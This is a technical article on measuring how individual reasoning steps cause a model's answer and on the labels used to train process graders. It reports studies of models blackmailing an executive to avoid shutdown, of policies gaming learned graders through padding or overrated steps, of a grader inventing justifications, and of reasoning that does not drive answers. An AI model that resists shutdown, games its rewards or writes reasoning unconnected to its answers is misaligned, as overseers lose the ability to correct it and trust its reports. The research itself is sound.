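A step's success rate averages over all the ways the completer might continue from it. Someone reading a finished solution usually wants to know what the step did in that solution, which depends on actual causes rather than tendencies. This is hard to determine with rollouts because the right answer might have come about anyway, by another route.

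### A backup that never had to act

Philosophers call this problem *preemption*. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, describes two mafia bosses, Don Corleone and Don Barzini, who respectively order Sonny and Turk to shoot the same police chief. Sonny arrives first and kills the chief, so Turk never fires. Corleone's order caused the death, but without it Turk would have killed the chief instead.

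In a second version, each stage can fail. Sonny obeys with probability 0.9 and hits with probability 0.5. Turk gets a chance only if Sonny doesn't shoot, and he then shoots with probability 0.9 and hits with probability 0.9. The chief's chance of dying is

$$\text{with Corleone's order: } 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.531$$

$$\text{without it: } 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

Corleone's order caused the death but made it less likely, because a poor marksman fired instead of a good one. Barzini's order raised the probability of the death from 0.45 to 0.531 but did not cause it.

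Fenton-Glynn, in *Probabilistic Actual Causation*, keeps the idea that causes raise probabilities but holds the backup fixed while comparing them. Let $X = x$ be the possible cause, $x'$ the alternative to it, and $Y = y$ the effect. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause if we can divide the other variables into two groups, $W$ and $Z$, and choose values $w'$ for $W$ such that

$$P(Y{=}y \mid do(x, w', z^*)) > P(Y{=}y \mid do(x', w'))$$

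Here $do(\cdot)$ means setting variables from outside, and $z^*$ is any subset of the variables in $Z$, at their actual values. The inequality must hold for every such subset, including the empty one.

In the shooting, $W$ contains the backup. If we hold fixed that Turk doesn't shoot, the chief dies with probability 0.45 given Corleone's order and almost certainly survives without it. $Z$ contains the process that leads from cause to effect, and the condition on $z^*$ tests whether this process ran to the end. Given that Sonny did shoot, the chance of death is 0.5, so Corleone's order passes. Barzini's order raises the chance of death if we hold fixed that Sonny doesn't shoot, but it fails the condition on $z^*$ because Turk didn't shoot either, and given that, the order makes no difference.

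### A line that the completer would have written later

Suppose a solution to the counting problem has found 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and its next line gives 6 as the number of multiples of both. From there the completer succeeds in 90% of rollouts. If it writes a different line instead, such as a check of the 20, it states the overlap later in 96% of rollouts and succeeds in 90% of those. In the other 4% it leaves out the overlap and answers 53. These rates are invented. Without the line the success rate is $0.96 \times 0.90 = 0.864$, so the line's measured effect is only $0.90 - 0.864 = 0.036$, although the final calculation uses the 6.

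The effect is tiny because a later line takes over, as Turk would have. The factor $1-p$ in the advantage is not why it is tiny, since the comparison is already with a different next step.

Fenton-Glynn's definition gives the answer a reader would expect here. In the actual solution, no later line worked out the overlap, because the solution already contained it. If we hold that fixed, removing the line that gave the overlap lowers the success rate from 0.90 to zero, so the line is an actual cause of the right answer. The guess of 47, which resembled the second gunman's missed shot, gets no credit under this definition, provided we can tell that the completer never used it.

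Applying such definitions exactly also takes a lot of computation. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, point out that the search covers exponentially many sets of variables that one might hold fixed. For one step in a 21-step solution, there are $2^{20}$ (about a million) sets of other steps, and each could need its own rollouts.

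### Replacing one sentence

Researchers have therefore tried simpler interventions. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took ten MATH problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They generated one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they ran 100 rollouts that left the sentence in place and 100 in which the model wrote a new one there. From the second set, they kept only the rollouts whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original, according to a sentence-similarity model.

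They then compared the final answers. If $S$ is the original sentence and $T$ its replacement, the *counterfactual importance* of $S$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ differs from } S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It can be computed when the correct answer is unknown, whereas ordinary rollout labels can't. But it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt. In the original counting example, the success rates after the two openings were 0.70 and 0.40. If all the failures give the same wrong answer, the better opening has an importance of 0.19 and the worse one 0.18.

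Sentences that make a plan, express doubt or backtrack scored higher on importance than sentences that recall facts or calculate. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranked calculations highest. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may follow almost automatically from an earlier plan, so the plan shifts the final answers more.

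In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20 bits from five digits at four bits each, overlooking a leading zero. The success rate falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. The result is 419,430, which gives the correct answer of 19 binary digits. The interruption test doesn't detect the importance of sentence 13 because deciding to convert a number doesn't help a model that must answer immediately. Sentence 13 is neither true nor false, so its importance can't measure its validity.

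At 100 rollouts per sentence, a solution of this length takes about 14,400 rollouts, compared with about 1,150 for labels based on eight per sentence. Even then, the method compares meanings only at the point of replacement, so if the overlap line disappears and comes back two lines later, its measured importance will be close to zero. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle outcomes with several sufficient causes.

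The same paper uses another method that avoids this problem and needs no rollouts. It blocks the model from attending to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. The later text stays fixed, so the model can't compensate by writing another sentence that does the same job. The results agreed weakly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention requires access to the model's internals, and it puts the model in a condition it never meets in normal use.

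### Keeping the content out

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) account for repetition. They remove a sentence, let the model continue, and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample from that point and search again. The sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds before its content stops reappearing. They then measure importance using only rollouts in which nothing like the sentence appears at any later point.

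For the overlap line, this excludes the 96% of rollouts that would have restored it. It resembles holding the backup fixed but blocks only backups with the same content. Suppose that when the overlap never appears, half of the rollouts end with the answer 53. The other half switch to counting the integers divisible by neither 3 nor 5, and 80% of those succeed. The success rate without the overlap is then 0.40, and the line's effect is 0.50. But the solution on the page never switched methods, so its answer depended entirely on the line.

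Macar and colleagues report resilience only for a staged scenario in which a model faces shutdown and can blackmail the executive responsible. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. All kinds of sentence had looked about equally important under the simpler measure from *Thought Anchors*, so repetition can hide differences in importance.

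On MATH problems, they ran a different test, inserting sentences into solutions and checking whether the next lines changed in response. Handwritten sentences had no effect 9.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for sentences the model itself had produced at that point. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect more often than the model's own, 24.5% of the time compared with 11.4%. A labeler who swaps a step for a handwritten alternative may therefore be partly measuring how the model responds to text it wouldn't have written.

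Each round of measuring resilience requires more sampling on top of the 100 rollouts per sentence. Macar and colleagues say the approach's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs, and they consider it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl defined probabilities for whether a cause was necessary or sufficient for an effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt them to written solutions:

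- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that a chain of steps would have led to the right answer in a case where the model had answered wrongly.
- The *probability of necessity* applies to a step in a chain that did reach the right answer. It is the chance that the answer would have been wrong if a corrupted version had replaced the step and the model had continued from there.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the chance that the original chain gives the right answer and the altered chain a wrong one.

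In practice, Yu and colleagues treat a chain as sufficient if its answer is right. If the full chain always gives that answer, the third probability is just the failure rate after the replacement. They estimate it from $k$ rollouts:

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V_i$$

Here $V_i$ is a validation model's judgment of the $i$th altered solution, based on its coherence and logic as well as its answer. The replacement and everything after it must differ in meaning from the original text. Without that rule, the overlap line would score $1 - 0.864 = 0.136$. If the rule keeps the overlap out and every rollout answers 53, the line scores 1.

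The score depends on what replaces the step. The definition requires an incorrect replacement, but in the simplest version of the procedure the model writes the replacement from the preceding text, and it may be correct. A step is much more likely to look necessary when its replacement is incorrect.

Yu and colleagues delete steps that score below a threshold. With Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct and the simplest kind of replacement, the results were as follows:

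| Problems | Steps before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| MATH-500 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
| AIME | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% |

Three quarters of the steps in the grade-school solutions were unnecessary by this test, but almost none of those in the competition solutions were. The procedure uses the known answer, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that a model would solve more problems unaided. The method requires $k$ rollouts and $k$ validations per step and, unlike ordinary labeling, a way to enforce the difference in meaning.

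Urbaniak and colleagues object that Pearl's probabilities don't account for which route was active in a particular case. They imagine a bank that checks men's credit and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her, so her gender doesn't seem necessary for the rejection. But she never failed a credit check, and if we hold that fixed, she would have got the loan as a man, so her gender caused the rejection. The rule about different meanings blocks one inactive route, the later repetition, but doesn't block other methods of solving the problem.

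Their own method samples sets of variables to hold fixed instead of searching them all. It needs a causal model that can simulate the alternatives, and it can miss a rare set that matters.

### Dividing the credit among the steps

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) ask how to separate skill from luck. In their example, a policy acts at random, and its first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward, regardless of the last action.

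The advantage is correctly zero for the last action on the luck branch, and it is +0.50 for the winning last action on the skill branch. But the first action gets zero on both branches, because a random policy wins half the time on either. Li and colleagues think the first action deserves more credit when it leads to a win by skill, since that win depended on both actions.

They set four requirements for causal credit:

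1. An action that didn't affect the outcome gets zero.
2. An action that did gets some credit, positive or negative.
3. Between actions with equal effects, the one that the policy would have taken anyway gets less.
4. Measured against the same baseline policy, a larger effect gets more.

Their solution uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players. Each player's share is the average of its contributions when added to each possible group of the others. Here the players are actions, and a contribution is the change in the outcome when a fresh choice by the baseline policy replaces the action. If the two actions that matter are the only players, a win on the skill branch gives the first action 0.125 and the last 0.375.

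However, the distinction appears only on average. If the coin toss comes at the start of the luck branch, the same calculation gives the first action +0.25 for a lucky win and −0.25 for a loss. These average to zero, but a single lucky win gives the first action more credit than a skilled win does.

The method is simpler for written solutions. Li and colleagues replay a sequence with some actions replaced, and keep the other original actions only while the replay is in the same state as the original. In a solution the state is all the text so far, so none of the original steps after the first replacement survive, unless the completer happens to write the same line again word for word. If the baseline is the completer, a replay whose first replacement is step $t$ succeeds with probability $V_t$, the success rate before that step. For a solution with $H$ steps and outcome $R$, the Shapley credit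 then works out as

$$\phi_t = \sum_{j=t+1}^{H} \frac{V_j - V_t}{j(j-1)} + \frac{R - V_t}{H}$$

We can therefore compute the formula from ordinary success rates, with no extra rollouts. In the earlier example of a solver that forgets what it was counting, the opening got an advantage of zero and the decision to report or subtract got +0.50. The formula gives each step 0.25, which fits a result that depends equally on both.

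It does less well with errors. The table returns to the solution that claims there are 34 multiples of 3 and then corrects itself.

| Step | Advantage | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|
| There are 34 multiples of 3 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| Correction: there are 33 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| There are 20 multiples of 5 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | +0.20 | +0.05 |

Both columns add up to 0.40 before rounding. The Shapley credit penalizes the false claim much less because it assigns the claim part of the credit for the success that followed.

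Li and colleagues tested their method in small simulated environments, not on language models. One was a grid where an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. Every step on the way got roughly equal credit when measured against random behavior, but the steps after the door got almost none when measured against a policy that could already navigate. Their third requirement is also unhelpful to someone reading a single solution, because it gives little credit to an indispensable step that the completer nearly always writes.

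### False lines that carry the answer

In the solution that reaches the correct answer of 47, a false count of 32 multiples of 3 and a false overlap of 5 cancel out. Replacing the false overlap with the true one gives 46, so the false overlap's probability of necessity and sufficiency is 1 unless the completer goes back and corrects the 32. With the success rates from the earlier example, the false overlap has an advantage of +0.50 and a Shapley credit of +0.17. The false count has an advantage of −0.10 but a Shapley credit of +0.07.

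Under Fenton-Glynn's definition, both lines are actual causes of the right answer. With the overlap fixed at 5, a correct count of 33 would have given 48. The classification is right, because the solution did reach 47 through these two errors, but it does not show that either line is false.

Of these methods, only Yu and colleagues' checks the reasoning, and its validation model checks the altered solutions instead of the original. A grader that checked the original would be an ordinary judge of validity. Combining such a judge with measures of contribution could show which errors matter. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues studied, few of the errors in solutions with right answers left the answer without a valid argument. A false line that has a large effect on a right answer is a good candidate for such an error, while a false side remark should have almost no effect.

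## What each kind of label does to verifiers and to trained models

If rollouts measure how useful a step is to the completer, a grader trained on them should be better at picking solutions with right answers than at finding wrong steps. Experiments with similar graders trained on different labels mostly support this.

### Finding errors and picking answers

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares graders trained on labels from rollouts, from a judge model and from people, using two tests, ProcessBench and *best-of-8*. In ProcessBench, the grader must find the first wrong step. In best-of-8, a seven-billion-parameter model writes eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and the grader rates each solution by multiplying its step scores. The test measures how often the top-rated solution has the right answer.

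| Training labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

In the last three rows, the two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so a grader isn't penalized for accepting a flawed step in a solution that ends correctly, and a stricter grader can score lower by rejecting that solution. Suppose one solution to the counting problem reaches 47 through two errors that cancel, and another correctly counts 53 integers divisible by neither 3 nor 5 but forgets to subtract that from 100. A grader that catches the cancelling errors but misses the forgotten subtraction will choose 53, while one that misses all the errors might choose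 the correct answer, 47.

The researchers also tested the graders on ProcessBench solutions that had right answers but wrong steps. The grader trained on their own rollouts found 22.2% of the errors, while the one trained on judge labels found 26.2% and the one trained on human labels found 38.2%. The grader trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found only 3.8% and was also the worst at best-of-8, so missing errors does not by itself improve best-of-8 results.

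The reversal on best-of-8 is only one percentage point, and a majority vote among the eight answers beat all four graders, with 66.2%. Multiplying step scores also puts rollout labels at a disadvantage. If a score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the score after the last step already covers the whole solution. Using only that score raised the larger rollout-trained grader from 65.9% to 66.7%, just above the majority vote. The graders trained on judge and human labels did best with the lowest step score, both reaching 65.6%. So the rollout-trained grader picked answers best of the three when the researchers used its scores as success rates.

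Two reward models can have similar best-of-8 scores but differ greatly in how well they find errors. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which gives a whole solution one score, reached 68.9% on best-of-8 and an F1 of 38.9 on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model of the same size, reached 69.3% on best-of-8 and an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench.

The researchers warn that tuning graders for best-of-N may produce graders that mainly check the answer. For four of the eleven graders they examined, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of the chosen solutions. Rollout labels alone don't explain this, since the figure was 44.5% for the original *Math-Shepherd* grader but 9.8% for another grader trained on the same data.

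### Thresholds, filters and progress labels

With three million training examples, the usual hard labels, which require one success in eight rollouts, gave an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. Requiring at least five successes lowered it to 36.6, and requiring all eight lowered it to 29.5. Best-of-8 accuracy fell less, from 65.5% to 64.4%. If steps with higher success rates were more likely to be valid, a stricter threshold should have produced cleaner labels. Instead, it probably marked many valid steps on hard problems as errors.

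More rollout data didn't help either, since training on 860,000 solutions had already given an F1 of 40.1. Discarding the solutions on which the judge and the rollouts disagreed raised F1 to 46.3. Training on the judge's labels for all 860,000 gave 46.5, so the filter did about as well with less data.

The filter made a much larger difference to the set of three million, where it kept half the examples:

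| Labels | F1 before filtering | F1 after filtering | Best-of-8 before | Best-of-8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 40.2 | 49.3 | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Hard | 40.2 | 66.5 | 65.4% | 67.2% |

After filtering, the hard labels match the judge's verdicts because the filter removed the solutions where they differed. The soft labels still vary with the completer's skill, so one valid step might get 3/8 and another 8/8. This variation is informative if the labels are meant to measure usefulness, but it lowered the score for finding errors by 17 points. The best-of-8 figures are weaker evidence against soft labels, since multiplying the scores penalizes them. The experiments also didn't include training on the judge's labels alone at this scale, so it is unclear how much the rollouts contributed to the 66.5.

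Some measures of usefulness expose errors better than others. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) labeled the same 80,000 solutions in several ways, trained graders on the labels, and tested them on PRMBench, a benchmark of particular kinds of faulty step. The grader trained on success rates scored 38.8, and adding the advantage under a second completer raised the score to 49.6. Their own label, which needs no rollouts, is the change a step makes in the model's log-probability of the right answer, minus the average change for several wrong answers. The grader trained on it scored 58.8.

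All three labels depend on the right answer and on how likely a model is to produce it. The gap probably exists because a success rate largely reflects how easy the problem is, and measuring the change at each step removes much of that effect.

### Newer graders

The graders above score each step directly, but many newer ones write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model of this kind, by reinforcement learning on different data, and compared it with commercial models that they only prompted. They tested the models on ProcessBench, Hard2Verify (a set of difficult proofs), and IMO-GradingBench (human-graded olympiad proofs). Scores on the last two are balanced accuracies, which weight correct and incorrect proofs equally.

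| Grader | ProcessBench F1 | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Trained on human labels (PRM800K) | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Trained on labels from Lean | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Trained to solve problems, final answers only | 71.2 | 33.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

The older, larger grader trained on PRM800K's human labels had an F1 of 56.5, compared with 83.0 here. Even the untrained model scored 74.3, so much of the progress on ProcessBench seems to come from better base models that reason before judging.

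Labels still matter on harder material. For the Lean labels, a model wrote each proof in English and Lean without seeing Lean's results. A second model then discarded proofs that failed only because of how the first had formalized them. This produced 10,634 labeled proofs without human annotation. The labels contain errors. In a blind audit of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, Claude Opus 5 judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train on a judge's labels for the same proofs, so some of the gain may come from practice with proofs.

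Training on final answers didn't teach the model to check reasoning. Its accuracy on its own validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it did slightly worse than the untrained model on all three benchmarks in the table.

### Judging reasoning on its own merits

Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding steps is safer than rewarding answers. If that is right, a model should gain nothing by reaching an approved answer through steps that nobody would approve.

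A label computed from final answers can't guarantee this. Suppose the answer key for the counting problem wrongly lists 53, and a solver has just counted 53 integers divisible by neither 3 nor 5. The solver matches the key only if it stops there instead of subtracting from 100, as the problem requires, so rollouts would label the subtraction "incorrect". Someone who read the step could see that it was right regardless of the key. Any fault in the answer check carries over to the step labels. If the key is right but a model has found an unsound way to match it, rollouts will favor the unsound steps too. Adding advantages to the outcome reward doesn't help, since it leaves the best policy unchanged.

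Rollout labels can still speed up learning, as Setlur and colleagues found, and they may do little harm if right answers mostly need sound steps. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn the second point into a theorem about GRPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem. Let $p$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the chances of a right answer after sound and unsound reasoning. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average training signals in a large group are

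$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{unsound: } -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

So whenever $\alpha > \beta$, rewarding final answers favors sound reasoning on average.

But $\beta$ is an average over all unsound reasoning, which can hide a successful shortcut. Here is a case with invented numbers, in which the average reward is 0.545:

| Reasoning | Share of solutions | Chance of a right answer | Difference from average reward |
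|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 0.90 | +0.355 |
| Unsound shortcut | 5% | 1 | +0.455 |
| Other unsound reasoning | 45% | 0.10 | −0.445 |

Unsound reasoning succeeds only 19% of the time overall, so the theorem's condition holds. Yet each use of the shortcut is reinforced more strongly than a sound solution. If training eliminates all unsound reasoning except the shortcut, $\beta$ becomes 1 and the condition fails. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce faulty habits that happen to produce right answers. The condition can also fail if sound reasoning succeeds too rarely. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that a poor base model may not reach right answers often enough even after correct intermediate steps.

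Wen and colleagues' experiments support a limited version of their claim. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on final answers, and counted a solution only if its answer was right and an eight-billion-parameter model judged its reasoning correct. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model scored higher at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks and zero on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

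In a separate training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, while a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. Final-answer rewards can't correct those solutions when every answer in a group is right, because every answer then gets the same reward.

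### Reasoning that the model doesn't use

Someone overseeing a model also needs the written reasoning to have influenced the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short at each token and checking how much the model's probability for its answer changed. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on final answers in 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less important to the answer in 19 of them. In 18 tasks, the measure ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote the reasoning.

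Yu and colleagues also tested whether a second model gave the same answer when it saw only the reasoning as when it also saw the question. This measure fell in 17 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. Neither measure assesses validity. The model could also learn many of these tasks about as well without writing any reasoning, so the results may not carry over to problems that need long reasoning. When the team added rewards for both measures, the reasoning improved without a loss of accuracy.

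*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures a related effect on frontier science questions, where final-answer rewards may encourage models to guess an answer and then verify it, because this earns the same reward as deriving it. The paper doesn't claim to have shown that training causes this.

### Policies that exploit their graders

Replacing the answer check with a learned grader creates a different risk, that a search or a policy in training can find steps the grader overrates. In an example from *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), the grader scored a step 0.973 even though it required $5 \le x \le -5$, which no number satisfies, and the search followed that step to a wrong answer.

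Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained graders on *Math-Shepherd* labels and used the graders' scores as the only reward when training a seven-billion-parameter model. With an ordinary process reward model as the grader, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the solutions became long and repetitive. If each step earns a positive score and training adds up the scores, the model can raise its reward by repeating a harmless line.

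Their alternative predicts $h_t$, the chance that step $t$ is the first after which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The reward is

$$r_t = \log(1-h_t)$$

The reward for each line is never above zero, so an extra line can't raise the total. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right. The policy trained with them scored 77.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Training with the ordinary process reward model gave 71.6% and 3 problems, and training by checking final answers gave 76.2% and 9 problems.

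This method discourages padding but not unsound reasoning. It treats every training solution with a right answer as free of wrong steps, as in Feng and colleagues' axioms. The guarantee from reward shaping doesn't apply, since the total reward is the grader's estimate and nobody checks the answer. A policy could still learn to write solutions that the grader overrates.

A policy can learn to exploit a grader trained on validity labels. Gadetsky and colleagues compared a grader trained on PRM800K's human labels with one trained on the same solutions using only a language model's joint assessments. When the human-label grader was the only reward, training collapsed within 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With the other grader, both models finished training without signs of exploitation. A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually exploited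 both graders.

This difference did not show up in best-of-8 selection, where the two graders scored 60.0% and 60.1%. Best-of-8 tests a grader on ordinary solutions much like its training data, whereas a policy in training keeps moving towards whatever the grader overrates. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't established why their grader was more robust, but they found that the smallest policy scored about four points higher on average when trained with it than with final-answer rewards.

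### Rewarding rigor

Some developers reward the quality of the reasoning itself. Mang and colleagues based their model's reward on a separate rubric for each problem, which penalized particular fallacies. Sudden jumps from invalid reasoning to a correct result became 71% less common.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* rewards rigor in proofs. Mathematicians gave proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The researchers trained a grader to predict these scores and list the faults it found. At first the grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons, so the researchers trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real. By that model's ratings, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

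The proof-writing model then had to submit an assessment of its own work with each proof. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment made up the other 24%, so the model received more reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it. As the proofs became harder to grade, the researchers ran many analyses of each proof and kept a reported fault only if most of the follow-up checks confirmed it. This process entirely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training.

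The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Human experts assessed these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the grader used in training. The results show that training can reward rigor without an answer key, although the model still depends on its grader to detect subtle errors.

### Matching the label to the purpose

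| Purpose | Suitable label |
|---|---|
| Finding errors | Validity, from people, a strong judge or a formal checker |
| Ranking solutions by their answers | Success rate after the last step |
| Ranking proofs | Validity of the whole argument |
| Guiding search | Success rate, with progress added to keep the search varied |
| Training for right answers | Advantages, combined with a check of the final answer |
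| Training for sound reasoning | Validity or rigor, from a grader that developers keep testing |
| Oversight | Validity, with evidence that the model relied on its reasoning |

Rollouts are easiest to justify for search, where it matters how likely a particular model is to succeed from a particular point. In beam search with 100 samples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 63.0% on MATH500 using Zhang, Shan and colleagues' estimate of that likelihood, compared with 58.0% using an ordinary process reward model.

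Ranking proofs requires judging their validity, and small graders are still weak at it. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' grader chose among 16 olympiad proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The same model trained on PRM800K picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, because it accepted about 79% of the proofs when only 30% were correct.

For oversight, a developer can use rollouts to decide which steps to examine first, such as those where the success rate suddenly jumps. The developer then has to judge those steps with a check that doesn't use the final answer. Otherwise, a model that has found an unsound way to pass the answer check will get good labels for the steps it used.
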